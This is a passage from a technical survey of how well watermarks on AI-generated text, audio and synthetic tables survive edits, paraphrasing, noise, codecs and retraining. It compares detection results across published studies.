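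The deletions barely affected four of the five, although changing 15% of the words is substantial editing. Wang and Li warn that detection can still be poor at the threshold set for unedited text. If the scores of marked and unmarked text follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.95 means detecting 50% of marked text at a 1% false positive rate, and only about 5% at the stricter limit of 3 in 100,000.

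*VOW* (2026) reports a similar discrepancy. Replacing 30% of the eligible words, such as nouns and verbs, with synonyms left most of the watermarks it tested with an AUC above 0.95 on long enough texts, but their true positive rates differed considerably.

Detection rates can fall steeply as the share of edited words grows. *MarkTune* (2025) tests two watermarks that put the pattern in the model's weights, the numbers it learns during training. Detection of the older one, GaussMark, fell from 80% when 2% of the words were deleted to 5% when half were. Detection of MarkTune's own scheme fell from 90% to 7%. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports strong detection at a 1% false positive rate until about 30% of the words had changed, in passages averaging 275 tokens. That scheme uses a strong bonus and only one neighbouring token as context, and by the formula above, both should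 help a watermark survive edits.

As with images, edits destroy a watermark's payload long before they prevent detection. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) tested several schemes that carry 32 bits without noticeably distorting the text. When edits changed 10% of the words, the detectors recovered almost no complete messages, and bit accuracy dropped sharply with further edits.

### Edits in the worst places

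Li and colleagues measured how much it matters which tokens are edited. They generated 400-token passages with Aaronson's watermark, using a setting that strongly favours the most likely words. The usual detector found 87.8% of the unedited passages at a 1% false positive rate. Replacing a random 5% of the tokens with synonyms lowered that to 64.7%, and replacing the 5% that carried the most evidence of the watermark lowered it to 30.2%.

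Finding those tokens requires the key. In the 200-word example with one predecessor, someone with the key would need to turn 22 green words red to get below the threshold. One replacement can affect two tests, so 11 well-chosen replacements could be enough, compared with about 50 random ones. For the image watermark discussed earlier, knowing the pattern reduced the necessary change about 200-fold. Knowing the key helps less with text because the smallest change is a whole token, so nobody can spread a faint change over every word.

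Even someone with full knowledge of the watermark must change many tokens to remove it from a long text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a text of 1,000 tokens, all green, in which someone changes 200 tokens in the most damaging way. At most 400 tokens stop being green, and the remaining 600 still give a z-score of 6.3. They estimate that removing the watermark from a long text of this kind requires changing about a quarter of the tokens.

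### The best detector for partly edited text

Adding up evidence from every token works well when every token carries the watermark. After heavy editing, most tokens add only random variation, which can hide the evidence from the few that still carry it. Li and colleagues worked out how much editing Aaronson's watermark can undergo before no detector can find it.

For a text of n tokens, they write the share that still carries the watermark as roughly n<sup>−p</sup>. They write the probability left for all tokens other than the likeliest as roughly n<sup>−q</sup>. A larger p means heavier editing, and a larger q means more predictable text. As the text grows longer, the best possible detector makes almost no errors if

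$$q+2p<1$$

If q + 2p is greater than 1, no detector can eliminate its errors. Detectors that add up a score for each token do worse, because their limit is at best q + p = 1/2.

For example, if p and q are both 0.3, about 6% of the tokens in a 10,000-token text would still carry the watermark, and the model would have given its most likely word a probability of about 94% at each step. The best detector's sum is 0.9, within its limit of 1, but the adding detector's sum is 0.6, above its limit of 1/2. The theorem describes what happens as texts grow without bound, so it doesn't guarantee detection at 10,000 tokens. When the text is unpredictable and q is close to zero, both limits approach p = 1/2, or about 100 surviving tokens in 10,000. The best detector therefore helps most with predictable text.

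The ideal detector requires the share of edited words and the model's probabilities, which are not available in practice. Li and colleagues' alternative, Tr-GoF, calculates for each token how often unmarked text would score at least as high. It then compares all the results with the even spread that unmarked text would produce, so a small group of high scores can stand out even if it hardly changes the total. Li and colleagues prove that Tr-GoF reaches the same limit as the ideal detector without that information. In their experiments, it detected more edited passages than detectors that add up the scores, especially when the edits changed the most informative tokens.

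Marked text is harder to detect when someone pastes it into a longer human document. With the earlier green share of 75%, 150 marked words have a z-score of 6.1, but adding 450 unmarked words lowers the score for the whole document to 3.1. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) tests a detector that searches for the continuous stretch with the highest score. Searching many stretches requires a higher threshold, but in the paper's tests this method worked much better than scoring the whole document when only a tenth of it was marked.

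### What the edits do to the text

Replacing words at random damages a text's meaning faster than it damages a watermark with a short context. If someone replaces 10% of the words, only 21% of 15-word sentences remain unchanged, and at 30% almost none do. But at 30%, about half of the word pairs that the detector tests are still intact.

Noise does less damage to a picture than to text. It can change every pixel slightly, and the viewer can still tell from neighbouring pixels what the area looked like. Words can't be changed slightly in this way, and replacing "faster" with "slower" reverses a claim. Replacing a few words at random can make a contract or a recipe useless.

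Choosing plausible replacements reduces the harm but doesn't eliminate it. In their first study, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had a second language model suggest replacements that fitted the surrounding text. Replacing 10% of the words lowered the AUC by only 0.01. Replacing 30% weakened the watermark much more but tripled the text's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the wording is according to a language model. In MarkTune's tests, heavy deletion and substitution also reduced fluency substantially, while paraphrasing preserved it better.

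### Rewriting by another model

Paraphrasing a watermarked text with a second model is like restoring a noisy picture. The second model keeps the meaning but picks words independently of the first model's watermark key, so the text can stay fluent while losing most of the evidence of the watermark.

In Wang and Li's comparison, deleting 15% of the words left SynthID's AUC almost unchanged, but rewriting the text with a general language model lowered it to 0.79. KGW's AUC was 0.90 after the same rewriting. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would then catch about 12% of SynthID passages and 30% of KGW passages. Sentence-by-sentence rewriting lowered both AUCs much less. VOW's own watermark had a true positive rate below 10% after paraphrasing, whatever its context length.

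Watermarks in paraphrased text are easier to detect when the text is longer, if the rewriter reuses phrases. In the second study by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, which used models available in 2023, the AUC after machine paraphrasing stayed above 0.85 at 200 tokens and above 0.9 at 600. The researchers also asked 14 graduate students to remove the watermark by hand while preserving the meaning. The students weakened the watermark more than the machines did, but on average the detector still found it after about 800 tokens, at a false positive rate of one in 100,000.

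The researchers calculate how much text a detector needs after rewriting. If green tokens remain more common than chance by a fraction ε, the average score reaches z when

$$T=\frac{z^2(1-\gamma)}{\varepsilon^2\gamma}$$

With half the vocabulary green and a z-score threshold of 4, a rewrite that leaves 55% of the tokens green must be at least 1,600 tokens long for the watermark to be detected. If only 52.5% are green, the text must be at least 6,400 tokens long, far longer than most emails or school essays.

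The formula helps only if some of the pattern remains. *Robust Multi-bit Text Watermark with LLM-based Paraphrasers* (2024), which tests watermarks added by rewriting finished text, notes that a paraphrase could happen to restore the original unmarked text, leaving no watermark to detect. In the tests of 32-bit schemes, paraphrasing reduced bit accuracy almost to the level of random guessing. An error-correcting scheme in *Block-wise Codeword Embedding for Reliable Multi-bit Text Watermarking* (2026) did better, recovering the full payload from 76% of paraphrased texts.

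### When a tolerant watermark vouches for false text

A watermark that survives small edits can remain detectable even when those edits make the text false. Pang (2024), in *No free lunch in LLM watermarking*, tested this by having a language model change fewer than three words in marked sentences to make them inaccurate or reverse their meaning. With the green-list scheme, 94.17% of the altered texts still scored above the detection threshold of 4. Pang checked 100 of them by hand and found that 92% were fluent and either contradicted the original or contained errors.

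In one example, a passage about early computers described a machine as 1,000 times faster than other calculators of its time. An altered version described it as 1,000 times slower and moved the first use of the term "computer" from 1945 to 1445. The z-score fell only from 4.93 to 4.36, so the detector still attributed the text to the watermarked model.

A less tolerant watermark would expose more of these changes, but ordinary editing would also be more likely to hide it. Pang therefore advises against relying on a robust watermark alone to prove that a text is authentic, and suggests adding a fragile, signature-based one that breaks when someone changes the text.

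## How much noise can audio watermarks withstand before listeners object?

The strongest audio watermarks survive random noise that any listener can hear, but others fail at noise levels that listeners still accept. Neural codecs, which compress sound and rebuild it with a neural network, damage watermarks far more than random noise does. They defeat most of the watermarks researchers have tested while leaving speech clear.

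### Hiding a pattern under louder sounds

A loud sound can mask a quieter one, making it inaudible, if the two are close together in frequency and time. Boney, Tewfik and Hamdy (1996), in *Digital Watermarks for Audio Signals*, used masking to hide a keyed random pattern. Their program divides a recording into short overlapping segments and estimates each segment's masking threshold, which is how loud an added sound can be at each frequency before people hear it. It then filters the pattern to stay below that threshold.

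Filtering alone spreads the pattern over the whole segment, so nothing masks it in any silence just before a sharp sound such as a castanet click. The program therefore also adjusts the pattern's loudness to follow the recording's energy.

Boney and colleagues tested the watermark against noise shaped the same way. The noise was almost inaudible, but nearly as loud as masking allows. Even when the audio was also compressed to MP3, the detector found nearly every watermark and raised almost no false alarms. However, the detector was given the original recording to subtract.

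Newer systems learn where to hide the pattern. AudioSeal trains two neural networks together, one to add a faint signal to the sound wave and the other to detect it after simulated edits. According to *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), the training includes a penalty inspired by masking. The detector scores every moment of a recording, so it can find a short marked passage in a longer one, and it also reads a 16-bit payload.

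WavMark works on a spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is over time. It writes the message with an invertible network and reads it by running the same network backwards. WavMark also hides a fixed synchronisation pattern, and its detector reports a watermark only if it recovers that pattern exactly. A third system, Timbre, repeats its message throughout the spectrogram and averages the readings over time.

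### Measuring noise and listening quality

The signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR, compares the energy of the recording s with that of the added noise n:

$$\mathrm{SNR}=10\,\log_{10}\frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{\sum_i n_i^2}$$

At a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 10 dB, the noise has 10% as much energy as the recording. At 20 dB it has 1%, and at 40 dB it has 0.01%. Unlike PSNR for images, which measures noise relative to the largest possible pixel value, SNR measures it relative to the recording itself, so the same hiss gives a lower SNR in a quiet recording.

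In *A Comprehensive Real-World Assessment of Audio Watermarking Algorithms*, Özer, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked five expert listeners to judge random noise at different levels. The listeners found it almost imperceptible between 40 and 60 dB, and audible but acceptable between 20 and 40 dB. The test stopped at 20 dB, so it doesn't show where noise becomes unacceptable.

PESQ and ViSQOL are computed scores that use models of hearing to compare a processed recording with a reference. Unaltered speech scores about 4.6 on PESQ, and researchers consider recordings that score above 4 nearly indistinguishable from the reference. ViSQOL runs from 1 to 5. *AudioMarkBench* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats 3 or more as good quality, while *SoK* (Wen, Innuganti and colleagues, 2025) calls 3 moderate and 4 high.

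SNR can be badly misleading when a program rebuilds the sound. In *VoxWatermark* (Sedaghati, Wang and colleagues, 2026), speech with vehicle noise at 10 dB had a ViSQOL quality score of 3.19. Speech rebuilt by the neural codec EnCodec at a very low data rate scored slightly higher, 3.31. Its SNR was only 1.15 dB, which means the error had 77% as much energy as the speech. The SNR was so low because the rebuilt wave differs greatly from the original at each instant, even though it sounds similar.

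### How much plain noise the watermarks survive

Özer and colleagues tested four watermarks on speech, music and environmental sounds. The table gives each watermark's strength as an SNR that counts the watermark as the noise and adjusts for changes in volume, so a higher figure means a fainter watermark. The ViSQOL scores measure the quality of the marked audio before anyone adds noise.

| Watermark | Strength | Quality | Bits correct, noise at 40–60 dB | Bits correct, noise at 20–40 dB | Complete messages, noise at 20–40 dB |
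|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSeal | 22.7 dB | 4.93 | at least 99% | at least 99% | 93% |
| Timbre | 21.9 dB | 4.59 | at least 99% | 98% | 80% |
| WavMark | 35.9 dB | 4.91 | at least 99% | 83% | 74% |
| SilentCipher | 49.1 dB | 4.98 | at least 99% | 63% | 29% |

All four watermarks survive noise that listeners barely notice. When the noise is audible but acceptable to listeners, SilentCipher loses most of its messages and WavMark loses about a quarter.

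SilentCipher's watermark has about one-twentieth the amplitude of AudioSeal's. When Özer and colleagues retrained SilentCipher with simulated damage and allowed a stronger watermark, it kept at least 99% of its bits and 96% of its messages under the same noise. The quality score fell only from 4.98 to 4.88. They changed the training and the strength together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

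WavMark's losses probably come more from its decoder than from noise erasing the pattern. At 20 dB, the noise has about six times the amplitude of the watermark. WavMark uses 16,000 samples per second, so by the averaging formula, a detector with one second of sound would still score about 20 standard deviations if it had the original recording and the exact pattern, both of which WavMark's decoder lacks.

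Wen and colleagues fixed the quality of the noisy audio instead of the noise level. They tested nine watermarks and counted one as robust if its decoder read more than 80% of the bits. When the noisy audio kept a ViSQOL quality score of at least 4, seven passed, while SilentCipher and an open-source program called audiowmark failed. When the noise lowered the score to 3, only AudioSeal and Norm-space, a scheme built on classical signal processing, still passed. WavMark and Timbre were among the five that failed only with the stronger noise, though Timbre's decoder still read at least 75% of the bits.

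AudioMarkBench, the first systematic benchmark of this kind, measured missed detections instead of bits. The table gives its results for music with added background noise, at measured false positive rates of 2% or less. Both AudioSeal columns are for the same watermark, read by its detection score in the first column and by counting payload bits in the second.

| Background noise | AudioSeal, detection score | AudioSeal, payload bits | Timbre | WavMark |
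|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 0% missed | 4% missed | 4% missed | 7% missed |
| 10 dB | 0% missed | 26% missed | 25% missed | 68% missed |
| 5 dB | 3% missed | 44% missed | 52% missed | 96% missed |

Noise at 10 dB is plainly audible. Vehicle noise in VoxWatermark scored 3.19, which suggests that sound at this noise level is just above the limit for good quality, although that score came from speech. AudioSeal's detection score still works at 10 dB, but WavMark fails in most recordings. Changes optimised with full knowledge of the detector were much more effective than noise, removing all the watermarks while keeping the sound acceptable.

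As with rotation in images, changes that move the watermark's pattern can damage it more than noise does. In tests by Wen and colleagues, all nine decoders recovered less than 60% of the bits after a pitch shift, even though the ViSQOL audio quality score stayed above 4.

### Why the noise results disagree

Most of the disagreement about how well WavMark survives noise comes from the noise levels tested. *IDEAW* (2024) reports that WavMark's decoder read 97.8% of the bits correctly at a signal-to-noise ratio of 35 dB, where the noise is about as strong as the watermark. Özer and colleagues measured 83% because their tests included louder noise, down to a ratio of 20 dB.

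The kind of noise also matters. WavMark did well against background noise at 20 dB but poorly against white noise, which has equal energy at all frequencies. In *CRAW* (Chernin and Fetaya, 2026), removing everything above 2 kHz made WavMark undetectable but left AudioSeal intact, so WavMark seems to rely on high frequencies. Speech is weak at those frequencies, so white noise easily drowns it out. Recorded background noise often has more of its energy at low frequencies, which would leave WavMark's pattern clearer.

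AudioSeal's results are harder to reconcile. In the LambdaMark tests described earlier, detection was close to chance at 20 dB, but Liu and colleagues found that the detector missed only 9% of marked speech after noise at 20 dB followed by MP3 compression. The tests might have used different releases of AudioSeal. One release places its pattern at higher frequencies than another, and white noise would do more damage to speech at those frequencies.

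WavMark's bit accuracy in the LambdaMark tests was near zero, perhaps because its detector did not find the synchronisation pattern and returned no message, and the test counted this as zero correct bits. This explanation is simpler than WavMark having reversed its bits. Özer and colleagues likewise recorded 0% for WavMark after neural compression, where random guesses would have scored 50%.

The studies also used different recordings. Timbre recovered only 65% of its bits from undamaged singing in the study by Wen and colleagues, but almost all of them from music in the other two benchmarks. The versions carried different payloads, so the cause could be the model, the singing or both. Liu and colleagues found that noise made watermarks undetectable more often in female voices than in male ones, for every method they tested.

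A detection threshold chosen for speech may not suit music. AudioSeal's false positive rate was below 1% on speech, but the same threshold gave 2% on music. Some versions of Timbre carry only 10 bits, too few to reach a false positive rate of one in a million.

### Why neural codecs do more damage than noise

A neural codec turns sound into a short series of codes, then generates a new sound wave from them. The codes have little room for details that listeners don't notice, so the codec tends to discard a faint watermark, much as an image restorer does. Ordinary codecs cause the same problem to a lesser degree. *Audio Codec Augmentation for Robust Collaborative Watermarking of Speech Synthesis* (2024) points out that classical watermarks often hide information using the same models of hearing that codecs use to decide what to discard.

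Chernin and Fetaya compared six watermarks on 2,620 speech clips, with thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate on undamaged audio. They report F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms. The table converts these to approximate detection rates, assuming equal numbers of marked and unmarked clips. The white noise was between 20 and 40 dB. For the last column, they added noise at 5 dB, with about a third of the speech's energy, then removed it with a neural denoiser. PESQ scores were measured on marked speech before any damage.

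| Watermark | PESQ | White noise | EnCodec | TiCodec | Loud noise, then denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSeal | 4.25 | 99% | 8% | 1% | 4% |
| WavMark | 4.16 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AWARE | 4.09 | nearly 100% | 15% | 4% | 76% |
| Timbre | 4.01 | nearly 100% | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| CRAW | 3.99 | nearly 100% | 98% | 71% | 99% |
| WMCodec | 3.17 | 93% | 2% | 1% | 13% |

AudioSeal and Timbre survive the white noise almost perfectly, but the codecs remove them from nearly every clip. A detection rate of 1% is no better than the false positive rate. The denoiser and white noise columns can't be compared directly, because the denoiser test added much louder noise before restoring the audio.

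In tests by Özer and colleagues, AudioSeal did better against EnCodec, with its decoder reading 96% of the bits and recovering 65% of the messages. They ran the codec at two to four times the data rate that Chernin and Fetaya used, so it kept more of the original detail. AudioSeal's architecture is also based on EnCodec's, and its training includes that codec. But after compression with DAC, another neural codec, AudioSeal read only 52% of the bits.

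CRAW is Chernin and Fetaya's own watermark, an extension of Timbre. They trained it on one neural codec, and it also survived EnCodec and, less often, TiCodec, which were not used in training. In tests on 200 clips, adding the codec and other damage to the training lowered PESQ, a speech-quality score, from 4.02 to 3.06. They later raised it back to about 4.0, partly by removing the watermark from the parts of the spectrogram where it most harmed the score. Because they used PESQ to choose those parts, the score may overstate the improvement listeners would hear.

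The codec used in training strongly affects which codecs a watermark can survive. In *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026), watermarks trained on two efficient codecs, Mimi and SNAC, generally survived older codecs, but training on one of the two did not protect a watermark against the other.

Özer and colleagues expect codecs to eventually remove inaudible watermarks, since a perfect codec would discard everything that listeners can't hear. CRAW shows that an inaudible watermark can still survive current codecs, at least in speech and with a payload of only 10 bits.

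## Can a watermarked synthetic table be altered and still be good for analysis?

A watermarked table can be altered and still be good for analysis if the watermark is in the fine detail of individual numbers. Noise that raises a column's variance by a quarter of one percent can hide such a mark, while averages, correlations and predictive models hardly change. Marks that tie several columns together survive that much noise. It is less certain that they last as long as the data stay useful, because researchers have tested this for only one use of the data.

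### Why anyone marks a synthetic table

A synthetic table contains made-up records from a generator that has learned the patterns in real ones. Hospitals and banks can share such tables where privacy rules stop them from sharing the originals. Owners also sell them, and a buyer can copy and resell a table at almost no cost. *TableMark* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an owner who hides a different code in each buyer's copy so that a leaked copy can be traced to its buyer, whereas a simpler mark only proves the table's origin.

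Tables are harder to watermark than pictures. Anyone can shuffle the rows without losing information, so a detector can't rely on their order. A table of 5,000 rows and ten columns has only 50,000 values, and a watermark can't make small changes to some of them, such as diagnoses.

### Hiding a mark in narrow intervals

*Watermarking Continuous Tabular Data Generation* (2024) describes a watermark that shifts values slightly into secret intervals. In a simple version, the embedding program divides a column's range into narrow intervals and uses a key to select about half of them at random. It then moves each value outside the selected intervals to the nearest selected one. The detector counts how many values lie in the selected intervals. In an unmarked table, about half of them do.

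In an unmarked table with 10,000 cells and intervals one thousandth of the column's range wide, about 5,000 cells would lie in chosen intervals by chance, with a standard deviation of 50. In the marked table, all 10,000 do, so the z-score is 100.

Now someone adds random noise to every cell. A cell that stays in its interval still counts as a match, and a cell that leaves it lands in a chosen interval half the time. If n is the number of cells and p is the chance of staying, the average score is

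$$z=p\sqrt{n}$$

Noise with a standard deviation of one interval width gives a p of 0.37. For much stronger noise, p is about 0.4 divided by the noise's standard deviation in interval widths. The table's figures are based on the assumptions that the column's own standard deviation is a fifth of its range and that both columns in the correlation receive the same noise.

| Noise (interval widths) | z-score | Increase in variance | A correlation of 0.600 becomes |
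|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 37 | 0.0025% | 0.600 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 0.25% | 0.599 |
| 30 | 1.3 | 2.25% | 0.587 |

At thirty widths, about one unmarked table in ten would score as high as the marked one. This is the clearest case of noise erasing a mark while leaving the statistics nearly intact. As with the lowest-bit mark in a picture, this happens because the steps are tiny compared with the variation in the content.

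The watermark is harder to remove from a larger table. With a million cells, the score is still about 40 after noise of ten interval widths, and lowering it to 4 takes noise of a hundred widths, which raises the variance by 25%. But this protection largely disappears if the key picks exactly one interval from each neighbouring pair. That rule keeps the nudges short, but it puts an unchosen interval right beside every chosen one, so slight noise spreads the values evenly across both. Noise of two widths then lowers the score to about 2 for 10,000 cells, and noise of four widths lowers it to about 3 for a million cells.

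Replacing many cells damages the watermark less than changing every cell slightly. If someone replaces 75% of the 10,000 cells with unmarked values, the z-score is still 25. *Watermarking Continuous Tabular Data Generation* reports a similar test result, in which the watermark in a single column was still detectable after 75% of the column's values were changed.

The same work also reports detecting the watermark after adding noise with a variance of 10 to data with a variance of about 1. This result is harder to explain, because if the intervals were narrow, that much noise should have erased the mark from every cell it reached. The result may depend on wide intervals or on noise in only some cells.

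### Spreading the mark across a row

TabWak, a 2025 scheme, places its pattern in the starting noise of a diffusion model that generates tables, much as Tree-Ring does for images.

*Robust Spectral Watermark for Synthetic Tabular Data* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes TAB-DRW, a method that adds a watermark to a finished table. It puts all the columns on a common scale and treats each row as a short signal. A Fourier transform rewrites the row as a sum of waves, each described by a cosine part and a sine part. Secret bits determine which sign, plus or minus, each sine part should have. If a small sine part has the wrong sign, the program flips the sign and makes the part smaller. Changing one wave makes small changes to many cells in the row, so the evidence of the watermark doesn't depend on the last digits of any single cell.

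The detector also has to recover the secret bits after someone shuffles the table. The key selects some of the columns, and the program ranks the rows by the sum of their values in those columns. A row's rank determines its bits. Small changes to the data seldom move a row far in the ranking, and neighbouring ranks have similar bits.

Zhao and colleagues prove a lower limit on the average score after random noise. For independent columns with bell-curve values, it simplifies to

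$$z\ge\gamma\sqrt{mN}\left[1-\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}-\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{\delta^2+\sigma^2}}\right]$$

Here N is the number of rows, m is the number of usable waves per row, and γ is the share of waves the program may change. δ is the fraction of its size that a sine part keeps when it is reversed, and σ is the noise divided by the column's standard deviation. With 1,000 rows, 11 columns and γ and δ both set to 0.5, the limit is 30 for σ = 0.1 and 15 for σ = 0.5. Even at σ = 1, where the noise doubles every column's variance, the limit is 7.

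### Noise, rounding and deletion compared

Zhao and colleagues compared TAB-DRW with four other watermarks on five datasets. Besides the interval mark and TabWak, they tested MUSE, which generates two candidates for each row and keeps the one with the higher keyed score, and TabularMark, which shifts a tenth of the cells in one column by secret amounts. The table gives average z-scores for 5,000 rows of Magic, a set of simulated telescope readings with ten continuous columns. They counted a watermark as detected when its z-score was above 6.

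| Watermark | No change | Noise, 10% of each value | Noise, 0.1 standard deviations | Ten levels per column | 10% of rows deleted | Two columns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval mark | 172.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 47.3 | 163.3 | 140.2 |
| TabularMark | 22.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 20.7 | 12.1 |
| MUSE | 35.3 | 16.0 | 9.1 | 14.5 | 33.6 | 7.2 |
| TabWak | 19.8 | 18.0 | 13.9 | 16.5 | 18.9 | 13.2 |
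| TAB-DRW | 61.4 | 46.2 | 40.7 | 45.1 | 58.3 | 17.5 |

The interval mark starts with by far the most evidence but loses almost all of it to noise of 0.1 standard deviations, as expected from the worked example. That noise adds only 1% to each column's variance. It also hid the mark in Shoppers, a table about online shopping, but left scores of 7 to 13 in the other three datasets. TAB-DRW scored above 20 on all five datasets under both kinds of noise, and above 13 when the researchers doubled the noise.

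Noise proportional to each value can harm the data much more. In a column of calendar years, for example, 10% noise typically moves a date by about 200 years. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this noise may make such columns meaningless. They kept this test to match earlier work and added the gentler one.

Deleting rows at random hardly affects any of the marks, because the score is proportional to the square root of the number of rows left. Removing 10% of the rows should multiply the score by 0.95, as it did for both the interval mark and TAB-DRW. By the same rule, someone would have to delete all but about 21 of the 5,000 rows to bring TAB-DRW's score down to 4.

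Replacing two columns with new values reverses the ranking. The interval mark lost about a fifth of its score, while TAB-DRW lost more than two thirds because every wave depends on the whole row. Replacement also breaks the columns' link to the rest of the table, so for an analyst who needs them, it does more damage than the faint noise that defeats the interval mark.

After rounding, each column has only about ten distinct values, so hundreds of cells enter or leave a chosen interval together. The z-score treats the cells as independent, so the interval mark's score of 47.3 is weaker evidence than it looks.

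### Useful for what?

The most common measure of a table's usefulness is how accurately models trained on it predict real records. By this measure, adding the watermark reduces a table's usefulness only slightly. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, TAB-DRW lowered the models' AUC by at most 0.011. On the Magic dataset, AUC fell from 0.823 to 0.818. These results are for watermarked tables with no added noise.

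Analysts also count records and calculate averages for subgroups, and a table can stop being useful for this work while remaining good for training models. Xia and colleagues tested both uses on four datasets. In the Beijing dataset, which is used to predict a number, 5% noise raised the typical error from 17% to 27% for counts that cover about 5% of the rows. The extra prediction error from training on the synthetic table instead of the original rose only from 0.108 to 0.113. In the Phishing dataset, where every column holds categories, changing a tenth of the cells raised the error in broad counts from 6% to 34% but lowered the models' AUC by only a further 0.005.

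Sharp cut-offs can explain part of the difference. If a query asks for records up to the year 2012, slight noise pushes about half of the 2012 records past the limit, but a predictive model can still learn the general trend. In Electric, a mostly numerical table, the same noise left the counts as accurate as before.

Xia and colleagues' TableMark stores its code in the sizes of clusters of similar rows. It sorts rows into 256 clusters, secretly pairs some of them, and uses which cluster in each pair is larger to encode one bit. The generator then produces the required number of rows for each cluster. Slight noise moves few rows between clusters, so the same cluster stays larger in most pairs.

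With 1,000 buyers and a 32-bit code, TableMark identified the right buyer in 99% to 100% of trials after 5% noise, altered cells, or deleted or inserted rows. The decoder accepts up to three wrong bits, which by the paper's formula gives a false positive rate of about 0.13%, slightly above the paper's stated limit of 0.1%.

However, tracing fell to zero for TableMark and all the methods it was compared with when an attacker trained a new generator on the marked table and released that generator's output. Xia and colleagues argue that this ruins the data, with a relative loss of more than 30% on every dataset, but their tables support this only in part. Retraining roughly doubled the errors in narrow counts on Beijing, but raised the errors in counts on Electric by only 18% to 25%. On the three classification datasets, AUC fell by only a further 0.004 to 0.012, which someone who only wants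 to train a classifier could accept.

### Does the mark last as long as the data stay useful?

In *RaMark*, Che, Chu and colleagues (2026) designed a watermark to survive retraining. They argue that a generator good enough to keep the data useful must also reproduce the mark, because the mark is part of how the columns relate to one another.

The key defines two weighted sums of the columns. The detector calculates both for each row, groups the rows by the first sum and averages the second within each group. In a marked table, these averages follow a sine wave with a secret frequency. A small adjustment at every step of generation steers the diffusion model's output towards this wave.

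Che and colleagues tested two datasets, Higgs Small from particle physics and House 16H on house prices, with 100,000 possible owners' keys. They allowed each watermark to lower model accuracy by at most one percentage point, then trained four generators on the marked tables. The table gives model accuracy as an F1 score for Higgs and as R², the share of variation a model explains, for House. The last column gives the highest AUC that any of seven rival watermarks reached on either dataset.

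| New generator | Higgs, F1 | Higgs, RaMark AUC | House, R² | House, RaMark AUC | Best rival AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.704 | – | 0.610 | – | – |
| TabDDPM | 0.685 | 1.00 | 0.598 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| TabDiff | 0.680 | 0.98 | 0.590 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| CTAB-GAN+ | 0.639 | 0.82 | 0.481 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| TVAE | 0.605 | 0.79 | 0.470 | 0.79 | 0.57 |

The mark and the data's usefulness declined together, as Che and colleagues predicted. The two best generators kept most of the models' accuracy and nearly all the evidence of the mark. Detection with an AUC of 0.80 is much weaker. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for text, a detector with that AUC would find only about 13% of marked tables at a 1% false positive rate.

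Che and colleagues also added uniform noise, deleted or inserted rows, and deleted columns. RaMark had the highest or nearly the highest AUC throughout, while noise quickly weakened the interval mark and TabularMark.

The mathematical argument rests on several assumptions. The attacker has neither the key nor the original data and doesn't change what the columns mean. The table has at least two continuous columns and enough rows in each group. Most importantly, useful data must have nearly the same distribution as the marked data, measured by how far rows would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If so, the waves in the two tables should have similar strengths, L<sub>A</sub> and L<sub>B</sub>:

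$$\Pr(|L_A-L_B|\ge\varepsilon)\le 4e^{-\ell\varepsilon^2/C_1}+\frac{C_2W}{\varepsilon}$$

Here ℓ is the number of groups and W is the distance between the distributions of the two tables' group averages. The constants C₁ and C₂ depend on the height and variance of those averages.

This formula gives no guarantee for tables like those in the experiments, so the evidence for RaMark is experimental. For a clean sine wave, C₁ is about 10,400 and the strength can't exceed 0.5. One of the Higgs settings had about 708 groups, so the first term is 3.9 even for ε = 0.5. That is useless as an upper limit on a probability, which can't exceed 1 anyway. The term would drop below 1 only with about 57,000 groups, almost one for every row.

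Usefulness also depends less on similarity to the watermarked table than the argument requires. The original data contained no secret wave, so a buyer's model doesn't need it. Someone with the key could subtract the wave and roughly recover the unmarked data, which would be at least as useful. The mark's survival therefore depends on the key staying secret and on attackers using generators that copy the wave along with everything else. A generator that smoothed out small ripples might keep the useful patterns and lose the mark.

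Noise could also blur the wave by moving rows sideways along it. If the noise has standard deviation σ in the first weighted sum and the wavelength is λ, the share of the wave's height that remains is roughly

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/\lambda^2}$$

A little noise can erase a watermark with a short wavelength, just as it can one with narrow intervals. Che and colleagues got strong detection when the data spanned between about 10 and 57 waves. If the data span ten waves and each column's range is five standard deviations, as in the interval example, noise of a quarter of a standard deviation leaves less than 1% of the wave's height and adds only about 6% to the variance. Data with long tails could have waves that are wider relative to their typical spread, which would tolerate more noise.

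Che and colleagues measured usefulness only by the accuracy of later predictions, so their results apply to people who train models on the whole table. The results don't show whether the watermark survives alteration by someone who needs only accurate counts or a few of the columns.

### Why the rankings conflict

Each team found that its own scheme did best or nearly best overall, and their results for the same rival schemes disagree sharply. For example, TabularMark scored close to zero under noise in Zhao and colleagues' tests, but Xia and colleagues recovered its code in 99% to 100% of trials.

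Differences in the settings explain much of this. Xia and colleagues used a version of TabularMark that shifted 15% of a column's cells, typically by 20% of the column's standard deviation, then attacked the table with noise of at most 5%. Zhao and colleagues used stronger noise. Their detector also used the leading digits of other columns to find the marked cells, and noise can change those digits.

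TabWak did well against noise on some of the datasets in Zhao and colleagues' study, but it never identified a buyer in Xia and colleagues' tests, even in unaltered tables. Xia and colleagues had extended it to carry a 32-bit code, and reading such a code is much harder than detecting a single mark. Zhao and colleagues also found that TabWak's official implementation saves the generator's internal representation of each table for later detection. A real detector wouldn't have that record, and Zhao and colleagues couldn't match the published results without it.

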